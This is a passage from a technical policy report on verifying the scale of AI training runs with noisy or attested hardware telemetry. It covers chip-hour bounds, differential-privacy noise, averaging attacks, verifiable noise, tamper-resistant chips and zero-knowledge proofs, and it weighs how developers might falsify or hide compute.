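No published work appears to add noise with a formal privacy guarantee to GPU counters. McDougall and colleagues considered this for Penrose but rejected it. *Synthesizing Probabilistic Saturating Counters with Differentially Private Formal Guarantees* (2026) covers counters that stop at a maximum value, not GPU telemetry.

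### A reader who needs the figure

Intel, NVIDIA and the browser makers could use blunt measures because attackers were not entitled to accurate figures. The makers lost nothing by adding noise that made a counter useless to an attacker, and they could close the counter if the noise failed. A verifier needs a figure accurate enough to act on, so a defence fails if it makes the report useless to everyone.

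TEEcorrelate is unusual because it starts from a reader with a legitimate need. Cloud providers use counters to spread work across their machines and to notice customers who attack other customers. Weissteiner and colleagues want them to keep that ability without learning customers' secrets. Their design works as follows:

1. The processor hides all counts until the customer's machine has completed about a million instructions.
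2. It then takes the true running total and shifts it by a random amount, at most 1,024 in either direction.
3. If the result is lower than the last figure it released, it releases the old figure again, so the counter never runs backwards.

Each release starts from the true total, so errors do not build up. After a billion events, the reported figure is still within 1,024 of the true total.

To test the design, the researchers assumed an attacker who knows everything except whether one event occurred. The chance that the reported counter goes up differs by at most 0.31 percentage points depending on whether it did. Detecting this difference with 81% confidence takes about 166,000 measurements, and that number quadruples each time the permitted deviation doubles. The table shows how the defence affects an attack that takes about seven minutes without it.

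| Largest deviation | Measurements per secret event | Time to recover an encryption key |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 165 | 20 hours |
| 1,024 | 166,077 | 825 days |
| 16,384 | 42 million | Over 500 years |

These are calculations, since no processor has the feature yet. The estimated slowdown is less than 0.1%.

The blurred counters remain almost as useful to the provider, which looks for big changes, such as a program suddenly causing tens of thousands of cache misses (times when data is not in the processor's fast memory). In a simulation with real counter data, the blurred counter followed such a surge closely. At worst, the provider would notice the surge one window late, a delay of less than a millisecond.

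A blurred counter can therefore still measure large differences while hiding a secret that changes the count only slightly. Weissteiner and colleagues say that the defence weakens when a secret changes the count by a large amount, and in extreme cases gives no protection. By their formula, a secret that changed the count by 100 events instead of one could be detected in fewer than 20 measurements.

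Compute efficiency is a secret of that kind. A chip in the example run performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and one percentage point of efficiency equals 10^13 operations a second. A deviation of 1,024 operations would be far too small to hide that. The designer would need a deviation that grew with the length of the run, because the gap in total operations between 40% and 45% efficiency grows every second, whereas a single bit of an encryption key changes the count by a fixed amount.

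The developer has some advantages over the defenders in these cases. A competitor who reads daily reports cannot interrupt the chips, choose their inputs or run a spying program beside the training job, and many of the successful attacks required one of these. The verifier can also agree in advance to receive very few figures, whereas the makers of processors and browsers had to serve programs that might query a counter thousands of times a second.

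## How much noise still shows the scale of a training run

Training scale is the product of four numbers:

training scale = number of chips × peak rate of each chip × compute efficiency × time.

The European Commission (2025) sets out this hardware method in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends this method over one based on the model's design. The hardware method works for any training technique, and the developer does not have to describe its methods.

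The total can still reveal compute efficiency, because dividing the example run's exact total by the 7.8 × 10^26 operations possible at full speed gives 40%. A verifier who wants to confirm the scale without learning the efficiency can leave out the total and use the other terms, or ask for a total with enough noise to make the division uninformative.

### Reporting only chip-hours

The example run takes 216 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. If the run's efficiency is between 25% and 60%, it performs between 1.9 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold. The verifier can conclude this without a counter of operations. A competitor can't infer efficiency from the chip-hour figure, because it would be the same at any efficiency.

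The Commission has made estimates of this kind. In its annex, it considered an image-generation model whose developer disclosed 200,000 GPU-hours, assumed 50% utilisation, and estimated about 10^23 operations.

Chip-hours are also easy to measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that data centres already bill by them, and that electricity meters on each server's power supply could count them. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept totals and averages instead of a log from every GPU. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, which makes individual logs unwieldy.

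The table shows what a verifier could conclude at each stage of the example run from chip-hours alone.

| Chip-hours so far | Days on 100,000 chips | Has the run passed 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 28 million | Up to 11.6 | No, at any efficiency |
| 28 to 46 million | 11.6 to 19.3 | No, unless efficiency is above 60% |
| 46 to 111 million | 19.3 to 46.3 | Unclear |
| Over 111 million | After 46.3 | Yes, if efficiency is at least 25% |

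The run passes the threshold on day 29, but the verifier could not be sure until 18 days later. Over the full 90 days, the conclusion holds for any efficiency above 13%, which leaves plenty of room for error.

### How safe is the assumed range?

Erben and colleagues put the usual efficiency of language-model training at 20% to 60%. With a minimum efficiency of 20% instead of 25%, the verifier would need 139 million chip-hours to confirm the threshold.

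Some runs fall near or outside these limits. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average efficiency of about 21% over 235,000 GPU-hours of pre-training, the main stage of training. Its compute estimate uses 14% for training on long texts and 8% for a separate stage called mid-context training. By the hardware formula, pre-training took about 5.5 × 10^22 operations. An outsider who assumed 50%, as the Commission did for the image model, would have estimated 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission's guide figure for calling a model general-purpose, 10^23, lies between the two.

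Efficiency could also fall as developers put more compute into the stages after pre-training. *EngGPT2* describes these stages as naturally inefficient, because the model generates text one token at a time and the chips often wait for one another. A floor based on pre-training would then be too high for the whole run.

The upper limit is less of a problem, because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a report on two language models, uses this to show that neither is subject to the EU's rules for systemic risk. At full peak rate, the chips that trained the larger model would have performed 7.1 × 10^23 operations, far below the 10^25 threshold. This argument doesn't require knowing the chips' efficiency, but the report also estimates the actual total at 4.6 × 10^23. The two figures imply an average utilisation of 65%, which is above the usual range. Assuming a uniform 30%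 would have given less than half the estimated total.

The peak rate can be uncertain too. Chips typically work about twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones, and a developer may want to keep its number format secret. If the example run might have used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the same chip-hours allow a total of up to 9.3 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format when several are in use, which tends to overestimate the total. That is cautious when checking that a run stayed below a threshold, but the slower rate is the cautious choice when confirming that a run exceeded it.

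Lawmakers could avoid the question of efficiency by setting the threshold in chip-hours. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, includes total chip-hours among the quantities a rule could use. The rule would have to allow for faster chips, for instance by multiplying chip-hours by the peak rate. *Piccolo* (2026), a paper on AI models for making decisions, reports its computing this way, as about 6,300 chip-hours on an Alibaba processor, or 2.8 × 10^21 operations at peak rate. It notes that the number of operations performed depends on the speed the chips achieved, which it does not report. The peak rate came from a presentation reposted online, so a law would need a better source.

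On this scale the example run measures 7.8 × 10^26, and a run that performs 10^26 real operations at 40% efficiency measures 2.5 × 10^26. Ignoring efficiency means a developer with better engineers could do more training under the same limit, but training scale is already a rough proxy for capability, and this makes it only somewhat rougher.

### Shared chips and borderline runs

Chip-hours measure how long the chips worked but not what they worked on. The developer might have used the same 100,000 chips to serve customers for part of the 90 days. At 25% efficiency, training would need at least 111 million of the 216 million chip-hours to reach the threshold, so the bound fails if other work took more than about 49% of the time. The verifier would then need a trustworthy breakdown of the hours between training and inference.

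A single chip can also run both at once. Erben and colleagues report that GPU utilisation can't be measured separately for each program on a shared GPU, and they recommend separate hardware where a rule treats two kinds of work differently. They think GPU sharing is probably rare in the largest training runs because managing the memory is too complicated.

Even a correct division between training and inference may not match the legal definition. When a developer trains a model on private synthetic data, the Commission counts the inference that produced the data, including inference for examples the developer threw away. It does not count exploratory experiments, tests of the finished model or intermediate results that chips recalculate to save memory, all of which add to a cluster's chip-hours.

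Borderline runs are even harder to judge. If the developer stopped the example run after 30 days, the run would have used 72 million chip-hours. At 25% to 60% efficiency, that is between 0.65 × 10^26 and 1.56 × 10^26 operations. The verifier would need to know the efficiency quite precisely to settle the case.

A second estimate from the model's size and training data might not help. It would require the details the developer most wants to hide. Erben and colleagues also cite evidence that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. They suggest treating a gap as evidence of wrongdoing only if it is implausibly large, for example more than tenfold.

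Baker and colleagues instead use chip-hours to check that a developer has no hidden workload. The verifier takes the number of operations the developer declared, assumes a high efficiency, and calculates how many chip-hours the work should have taken. If the verifier assumes 60% efficiency, the example run accounts for 144 million of its 216 million chip-hours. The other 72 million would look suspicious, since at 40% efficiency they are enough for another 10^26 operations. But this developer has hidden nothing and is just less efficient than the verifier assumed. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the best achievable efficiency, or helping the developer to reach it. Either way, the verifier needs the declared number of operations, which together with the chip-hours reveals the developer's efficiency.

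### Adding noise to the logarithm

A verifier who needs a figure for the total itself could ask for one with Laplace noise. It makes sense to add the noise to the total's base-10 logarithm, because the logarithm turns the product of four terms into a sum:

log(total) = log(chips × peak rate × time) + log(efficiency).

A competitor who knows the first part can subtract it, leaving the logarithm of the efficiency plus the noise. On this logarithmic scale, the gap between two possible efficiencies doesn't depend on the size of the run, so one noise setting protects small and large runs equally.

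Suppose the developer wants to make 35% and 45% efficiency hard to tell apart, with an epsilon of 1. The base-10 logarithms of the two efficiencies differ by log(45/35), or 0.109, so the noise needs a scale of 0.109. Under this form of metric privacy, a report can shift a competitor's odds between 35% and 45% by a factor of at most 2.72, and between 25% and 60% by a factor of at most 33.

The logarithm of the example run's total is 26.49. If the software draws noise of 0.08, it reports 26.57, or 3.7 × 10^26 operations, and a competitor who divides by 7.8 × 10^26 gets an efficiency of 48%. In 95% of cases, the reported total will be within a factor of 2.1 of the true total, so the calculated efficiency will be between 19% and 85%. In half of all cases it will be between 34% and 48%, but a competitor could have guessed that range without a report.

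The report puts the run on the wrong side of the threshold if the noise is larger than the gap between log(total) and 26, and in the wrong direction. For a total C above 10^26, the probability is

½ × e^(−log(C/10^26) / 0.109), or roughly ½ × (10^26/C)^4.

Because of the fourth power, errors quickly become rare as the run grows. The example run would appear below the threshold in 0.5% of cases, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 in 10%, and one of 1.1 × 10^26 in 34%. The formula is symmetrical, so a run of half the threshold would appear above it in about 3% of cases.

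The table shows how these figures change with epsilon. The second column gives the highest confidence a competitor can reach about whether efficiency was 35% or 45%, if they start at 50% confidence.

| Epsilon | Competitor's confidence, at most | Uncertainty in the total (95%) | Wrong for 3.1 × 10^26 | Wrong for 1.5 × 10^26 | Wrong for 1.1 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | Factor of 4.5 | 5% | 22% | 41% |
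| 1 | 73% | Factor of 2.1 | 0.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 88% | Factor of 1.5 | 0.006% | 2% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.3% | Factor of 1.2 | Under 0.001% | 0.02% | 8% |

For a run three times the threshold, an epsilon of 1 protects the developer reasonably well and rarely misleads the verifier. No setting does both for a run of 1.1 × 10^26. Even at an epsilon of 5, which offers almost no privacy, 8% of reports on such a run would be wrong.

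A verifier that raises its threshold for acting on a report will make fewer false accusations but miss more violations. With an epsilon of 1, to keep the chance of wrongly accusing a developer whose run stayed at or below 10^26 to at most 2.5%, it should act only on reports above 2.1 × 10^26. It would then miss the example run in 11% of cases instead of 0.5%.

Noise of this size would often exceed the 30% error that the EU allows in a developer's own estimate. At an epsilon of 1, about three in ten reports would fall outside that margin. An epsilon of about 2.5 would bring 95% of reports within it, but a competitor could then become 92% sure whether efficiency was 35% or 45%.

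### Is the noisy total worth having?

If the verifier already has the chip-hours, a noisy total adds little. From the chip-hours, the verifier can place the example run between 1.9 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26, so the top of the range is 2.4 times the bottom. The noisy total has a wider 95% range, with a top 4.5 times the bottom, and the true value can still fall outside it. The noisy total doesn't help with the 30-day run either, because the noise hides the small difference in efficiency that would decide the case.

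The noisy total is more useful when the verifier doubts the assumed range of efficiency. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A developer that wanted to exaggerate its progress could keep 100,000 chips switched on and nearly idle. The chip-hours would match the example run's, but the verifier could almost certainly detect the idling from the noisy total. For instance, an average efficiency of 1% would give a true total of 7.8 × 10^24, and noise would push the reported total above 10^26 only about once in 50,000 reports.

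How much accuracy the verifier should give up also depends on how secret efficiency is. Erben and colleagues think that utilisation may be confidential but is usually less sensitive than the model's architecture or the details of its training data. Outsiders already make assumptions about it. For example, *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses the 38% to 43% that Meta published for Llama 3.1 as a realistic range when it estimates the GPU-hours of other training jobs. A developer that has reached 55% therefore has much more to hide than one at 40%, which would lose little if a competitor confirmed that guess.

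### Daily reports with fresh noise

These error rates are for a single report on the whole run. Suppose the verifier wants a report every day, and the software adds fresh noise to each one with the same scale of 0.109. The example run's efficiency stays at 40%, so a competitor can subtract the known terms from each report and average the 90 results. The noise in one report has a standard deviation of 0.154. Averaging divides this by the square root of 90, leaving 0.016, or an error of about 4% (1.5 percentage points of efficiency).

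The same attack works whether the software reports each day's operations or the running total, since the competitor knows how many days have passed. The competitor can do slightly better by taking the median of the 90 results instead of the mean, because Laplace noise is sharply concentrated around zero. The median's typical error is 1.1 points, so after 90 days the competitor can measure a difference far smaller than the ten points the developer wanted to hide.

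Adding more noise to each report doesn't solve the problem. Under the basic rule for repeated reports, if the overall epsilon is 1, each of the 90 daily reports gets an epsilon of 1/90, which requires a noise scale of 9.8. Each report would then be uncertain by a factor of about 10^29, making it useless to the verifier. A less demanding goal is to make the average of all 90 reports no more accurate than one report was before. That requires a daily noise scale of about 1, which still makes each report uncertain by a factor of more than 1,000.

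The software could instead draw one random offset at the start and use it throughout, a form of memoisation. Adding this offset to the logarithm of each total multiplies every total by the same secret factor. Averaging the reports then removes none of the noise, so 90 reports on a steady run reveal no more about its efficiency than one. If the factor were 1.2, the reported total would cross 10^26 on day 25 instead of day 29.

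The fixed factor has two weaknesses. It preserves proportional changes exactly, so if the engineers raised efficiency from 38% to 42%, the reported daily work would still rise by 10.5%. Also, if the developer published the true total, perhaps in a description of the finished model, a competitor could calculate the factor and correct every earlier report.

Each run also needs its own offset, because otherwise one disclosure would expose every run. But separate offsets average out over several runs. If a developer trained ten models at about the same efficiency, the average of the ten final reports would typically be within 12% of the truth, or about 5 percentage points at 40% efficiency. The verifier can slow this by asking for fewer reports, but a developer with a long series of large runs will gradually reveal its usual efficiency.

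### What scale reveals about the model

Some information necessarily goes with the total. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token,

training scale ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Erben and colleagues find that this approximation differs from a detailed calculation by about 6%. Any report that confirms a run's total operations therefore also confirms this product, however much noise is added to the efficiency figure. For example, a run above 10^26 operations on a model with 100 billion parameters must have used at least 167 trillion tokens.

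To get the model's size, a competitor has to guess how many tokens the developer used per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known rule, which came from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. For a fixed amount of computation, that study found the best results at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting 20 into the formula gives

parameters ≈ √(training scale / 120).

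For the example run, this guess is 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The noise on the total changes the guess only slightly. The guessed model size grows with the square root of the total, so an error of a factor of 2.1 in the total becomes a factor of less than 1.5 in the size. Hiding the size would take much more noise than hiding the efficiency, and that much noise would prevent the verifier from confirming the scale.

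The rule is a poor guide to current models, which helps the developer. It minimises only the cost of training, but a company also pays for every answer the finished model gives. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so developers go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a ratio of about 1,900 for Meta's smallest Llama 3 model.

Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which route each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Only the parameters a token passes through, called active parameters, count towards the number of operations. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lists three large open models of this kind, with about 480 to 700 tokens per active parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) examines 257 models whose developers had published token and parameter counts. The median mixture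 of experts used 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

The next table applies several ratios to the example run. The figures for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from a dataset by the research group Epoch AI.

| Basis for the guess | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 20 | 1.6 trillion |
| Llama 3.1, largest model | 39 | 1.2 trillion |
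| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 360 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 650 | 280 billion |
| Median mixture of experts | 1,640 | 180 billion |

The largest guess is nine times the smallest, even with an exact total. A competitor can narrow this range a little, since the highest ratios of tokens to parameters are unlikely in such a big run. At 1,640 tokens per parameter, the example run would need about 290 trillion tokens, compared with the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The ratio also tends to fall as models grow. For models that use all their parameters for every token, *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* reports a median ratio of about 6,800 below one billion parameters and 210 between 10 billion and 100 billion.

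However, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with published weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a competitor using last year's ratio would overestimate the number of active parameters by about 75%.

The Chinchilla rule fails badly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and took roughly 9.4 × 10^24 operations to train. From that operation count, the rule predicts 280 billion parameters, nearly six times the active number and about a sixth of the total. The total is harder to estimate than the active number because parameters that a token does not pass through add no arithmetic.

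### If the number of chips is secret

The analysis so far assumes that the competitor knows how many chips the developer used. If it doesn't, the exact total reveals much less. Dividing the example run's total by the peak rate and the length of the run gives 40,000, the number of chips that could have done the work at 100% efficiency. The developer might have used 100,000 chips at 40% efficiency, 80,000 at 50% or 160,000 at 25%. Not knowing the chip count limits what the competitor can infer, as noise would, so the verifier could receive an exact total.

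This protection lasts only while the cluster's size stays secret, and the size of a large cluster is hard to hide. Companies often announce it. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and a cluster of 100,000 that the AI company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. They suggest that regulators could map large clusters from public reports, chip sales, satellite images and energy use, and a competitor has access to some of the same sources. If a competitor could estimate the number of chips to within 20%, the exact total would put the example run's efficiency between 33% and 50%. If it had an invoice with the exact number, it could also work out the exact efficiency. The guarantee from Laplace noise would hold in both cases.

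Chip-hours, by contrast, protect efficiency but reveal the number of chips to anyone who knows the run's dates, since 216 million chip-hours over 2,160 hours means 100,000 chips. Leaving out the dates helps somewhat, but large runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a competitor with only the chip-hours could still estimate the number of chips at between about 74,000 and 148,000.

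A government might want to hide the number from a rival state that is also the verifier. Noise could do this, but it would make the total much less accurate. Making a cluster hard to distinguish from one twice its size, with an epsilon of 1, requires noise with a scale of log(2), or 0.301. The total would then be uncertain by a factor of eight at 95% confidence, and the example run would appear below the threshold in about 10% of cases.

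A verifier who doesn't know how many chips exist also can't tell whether the reports cover all of them. A developer could report honestly on 50,000 chips and train a second model on another 50,000. Shavit therefore proposes that the countries that make AI chips track them through the supply chain, so that owners can't understate how many they have. With that record, the verifier could calculate the maximum number of operations all the chips could have performed, which in the example is 7.8 × 10^26 in 90 days. The verifier could then ask the developer to account for how it used the chips during that time.

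## Checking that the blurring is honest, or sending only a verdict

The calculations so far assume that the chips report truthfully and that their software adds the agreed noise. That assumption is reasonable for phones and PCs, because few people gain anything by making a device misreport how long they used an app. But a developer whose training run is about to cross a legal threshold could gain a great deal from a false report, and it controls the building, the machines and most of the software.

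Noise also makes a false report harder to expose. Suppose a run performs 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the software adds the Laplace noise described earlier to the logarithm of the total (a scale of 0.109, for ε = 1). The developer replaces the report with 0.8 × 10^26. The verifier can't rule this figure out, because genuine noise would produce a figure that low or lower about 4% of the time. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this a "perfect alibi", since revealing the noise would defeat its purpose. The alibi weakens if the developer does this repeatedly, because the chance of genuine noise lowering the reports of five such runs that much is about one in ten million.

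The developer has its own reason to want a check, because missing noise would expose its secrets. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research that found one component of Apple's system running with differential privacy switched off.

### The reading, the noise and the software

A verifier has to trust that the noise came from the agreed distribution, that the software combining it with the reading is the agreed version, and that the reading itself reflects what the chip did, since a forged reading is worthless even with correct noise.

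Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of cheat. A customer who rents GPUs controls only its own programs, so the cloud provider can read the counters without the customer's help. A company that owns its GPUs controls the whole software stack and can make it return any number it likes. Against an owner, their classifier works only if the hardware provides three guarantees:

1. **An untampered reading.** The monitoring program reads the counters from a source that the owner can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the chip's firmware.
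2. **An authenticated channel.** A key rooted in the hardware signs the readings. Each signature also covers a fresh random number, so the owner can't replay a log from an innocent day.
3. **Verified software.** Attestation shows that the monitoring program is the right one. Otherwise the owner could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

For blurred telemetry, the third guarantee would have to cover the code that averages, rounds or adds noise.

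Current chips fall well short of this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log, and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use and puts on-chip metering of operations in the "requires R&D" category. Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari considers it the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because engineers designed those counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

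An outside instrument can expose some false readings. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug, matching the timestamps to within half a second. Nobody tampered with the GPU in these tests. A plug also measures the whole computer's power, so a small forgery could be hard to detect.

### Measuring a chip that nobody trusts

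Monfared and colleagues asked what a verifier could still learn if both the host computer and the GPU might be compromised. Their answer is to set the chip a task and time the response, since a chip that is busy with something else will take longer. They tested four kinds of task:

- a puzzle that the chip can solve only by trial and error, using a lot of memory
- a similar puzzle built from matrix multiplications, which occupies the tensor cores
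- a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before
- a calculation on a large block of random data that the chip must keep in its own memory

In the memory test, the verifier sends the block, then asks at an unpredictable moment for a calculation that uses it. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory this way. When they moved the block to the host computer's memory, the response took over 350 milliseconds longer. They then ran language models on the same chip. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, did not fit beside the block and pushed part of it out, which delayed the response.

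The other three tasks drew noticeable extra power and slowed the language models. The memory test did neither, but it left only about 20 of the chip's 80 gigabytes free. It would therefore work better on chips that a developer says are idle than on chips in a training run, which need their memory.

The evidence is preliminary. Monfared and colleagues ran the tasks alongside inference workloads, not training, and don't report how often the method gives false alarms or misses real use. Their method also doesn't try to stop a developer from passing the task to another GPU of the same model. They describe the results as indicators of use, not proofs. A late response can be evidence against a claim that a chip was idle, but it doesn't show how many operations the chip performed. The delay on the matrix puzzle also depends on how busy the tensor cores are, so a developer might want the verifier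 to blur these timings too.

### Noise that both sides can check

If the reading is genuine, cryptography can show that the noise is too. The method that Biswas and Cormode designed relies on commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the developer sends a number that hides a value but prevents the developer from changing that value later. To create noise for a count:

1. The developer picks a secret bit, sends a commitment to it, and proves that the envelope contains either 0 or 1 without revealing which.
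2. The developer and the verifier toss a public coin together. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides the toss. Neither can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number.
3. If the coin comes up 1, the developer flips its secret bit. Otherwise it leaves the bit alone.
4. They do this many times in parallel, and the developer adds the resulting bits to the true count.

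The public coin is fair, so each final bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the developer picked. If a developer that wants a low total picks 0 a thousand times, about 500 of the coins still come up 1, so the noise is about 500, which the verifier expects and subtracts. A verifier who guessed that all the secret bits were 0 could also add up the public coins and remove the noise exactly, so the developer has to pick its bits at random to keep the noise secret.

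Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden values, so the verifier can multiply the commitments to the readings and the noise bits and check that the result matches the reported total, without opening any of those commitments.

For a count over a million inputs, the computation took about 19 seconds on an Apple laptop processor, excluding the time to send messages. Halving epsilon quadruples the number of coins. Even so, the time needed would be trivial for a verifier who wants one report a day.

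The proof covers only what happens after someone commits to the reading. In the setting Biswas and Cormode studied, members of the public commit to their own data, and the server that adds it up can't change it. In a training run, the developer owns both the chips and the server, so it could commit to a false reading and the rest of the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the chip's hardware would have to make the commitment itself when it takes the reading, so the scheme depends again on the first of Rahman and Tajdari's guarantees.

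### False reports under local noise

In the local model, where each chip adds its own noise, a few dishonest chips can do far more damage. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) explain in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that strong noise leaves only a faint signal in each message, so the server has to magnify the messages to recover the average, which magnifies the false ones too.

Suppose the chips in the example run use Microsoft's one-bit reports and their true average activity is 40%. A developer that wants to hide the run has to push the estimate below 13%. It could feed a false reading of zero to the software on some of the chips and let that software add noise as usual, or it could bypass the software and make those chips always send 0.

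| What the dishonest chips do | Fall in the estimate if 1% of chips do it | Share of chips needed to hide the run |
|---|---|---|
| Add honest noise to a false reading of zero | 0.4 points | 68% |
| Always send 0, with ε = 1 | 1 point | 28% |
| Always send 0, with ε = 0.1 | 9.9 points | 2.7% |

Inspectors who dismantled 20 chips at random would almost certainly find a dishonest one in the first two cases, but would have only a 42% chance of finding one in the third.

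Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove that this weakness affects every local method in which each device sends a single message. When the server estimates the frequencies of many categories, the total damage across them also grows roughly with the square root of the number of categories. They suggest attesting the software on each device, or using cryptography to get the effect of a trusted computer that adds noise only to the total. With noise on the total, a dishonest chip can shift the result by no more than its own share.

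This matters when tampering with each chip takes a lot of work, for instance because someone has to open its casing. It doesn't make much difference if a developer can tamper with every chip as easily as with one.

### What certified noise costs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, could also generate the noise and attest to it. Ge and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on the harder problem of giving regulators evidence that a developer added noise at every training step, as some do to protect the people whose data the model learns from. The work concerns training data, not telemetry, but it gives an idea of the overhead.

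In this design, ordinary GPUs do the heavy arithmetic. An enclave on the host's main processor draws the noise, keeps the official copy of the model and recalculates a random sample of the GPUs' work. On language-model tasks, this increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9%. Running everything inside the enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long as normal training. Blurring telemetry should take far less computation than either approach, since the enclave would add noise to a few totals a day.

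A GPU and a processor round numbers slightly differently, so the enclave in Ge and colleagues' scheme has to accept small discrepancies, and a cheat can hide small changes among them. They therefore limit the total discrepancy over the run as well as the size of each one. The same problem would arise with telemetry, and a verifier comparing chip readings with a power meter could use the same approach. If honest errors of 2% a day were independent, they would average out to about 0.2% over 90 days, so a gap that stayed at 2% in the same direction would need explaining.

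The noise is only as trustworthy as the enclave. Monfared and colleagues list several successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves and cite a cheap one on NVIDIA's version. A developer has the machines in its own building for months, so it has plenty of time to try such attacks.

### Releasing only a verdict

Hardware that both sides trust to read the counters and add noise could also do the whole calculation on exact data and release only the answer. This is the best argument for sending a verdict instead of a blurred record, because a verdict requires much the same trust and reveals much less.

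*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known proposal, flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" that monitors all data entering or leaving the chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key the guarantee processor uses to sign its statements. The guarantee processors on many chips could jointly certify that "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" without revealing the exact number.

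Whenever a chip sends an intermediate result to another chip, its guarantee processor would attach a receipt, which is a signed record of the operations behind that result. Someone could trace the final model's receipts back to the random numbers that training started from, but the last guarantee processor needs to release only the conclusion.

Adding up receipts can count the same operations twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same project, gives an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a tally of 3,000. If the first chip added that tally to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip and updates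 an entry only when it receives a higher figure. The list takes up about 30 megabytes for a million chips, so the example run would need about three megabytes.

A dishonest developer might also hide operations by bringing the output of a secret run into the cluster disguised as ordinary training data. Under the proposal, auditors could inspect outside data and sign its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Alternatively, the system could make the chips wait before using outside data. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to train a model with 10^27 operations by restarting from earlier results.

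### Accounting for the rest of the chips

A verdict on one model shows nothing about other models that the developer may have trained in secret. Petrie and colleagues therefore adopt Baker and colleagues' idea of compute accounting, in which receipts for all the work in a data centre must add up to its full capacity.

Suppose a different developer has the same 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Its receipts might show 60 million for a training run below the threshold, 130 million for serving customers and 26 million of idle time. To keep the developer's efficiency secret, the guarantee processors could check this sum on the exact logs and report to the verifier only that no run passed 10^26 and that no chip-hours are missing.

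A developer could still evade the scheme by training several smaller models separately, each below the threshold, and combining them into one system. It could also move a model to chips outside the scheme and continue training there. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively to allow for such evasions.

A bigger obstacle is that flexHEG does not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could justify fully trusting such hardware before it is widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

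Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement about on-chip verification in general. They count it as one of six largely independent ways to check an agreement, along with network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Security features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they raise severe security problems, including one side's distrust of the suppliers. A country that buys its AI chips from a rival would have to be sure they contained no hidden back door.

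### Proofs in place of trusted chips

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic argument that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can show that each step of a calculation followed the rules. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that combine proofs of individual training steps into one certificate for the whole run.

Such proofs have required far too much computation for large models. Most of them conceal the weights and the data, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they do not conceal the training process, because the public checking procedure describes it. An AI developer using one would be publishing much of what it wanted the blurred telemetry to protect.

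*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way around both problems. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights, and a private description of the model and training procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while taps on the network record hashes of the messages between servers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove only that those steps, not the whole run, followed the private description.

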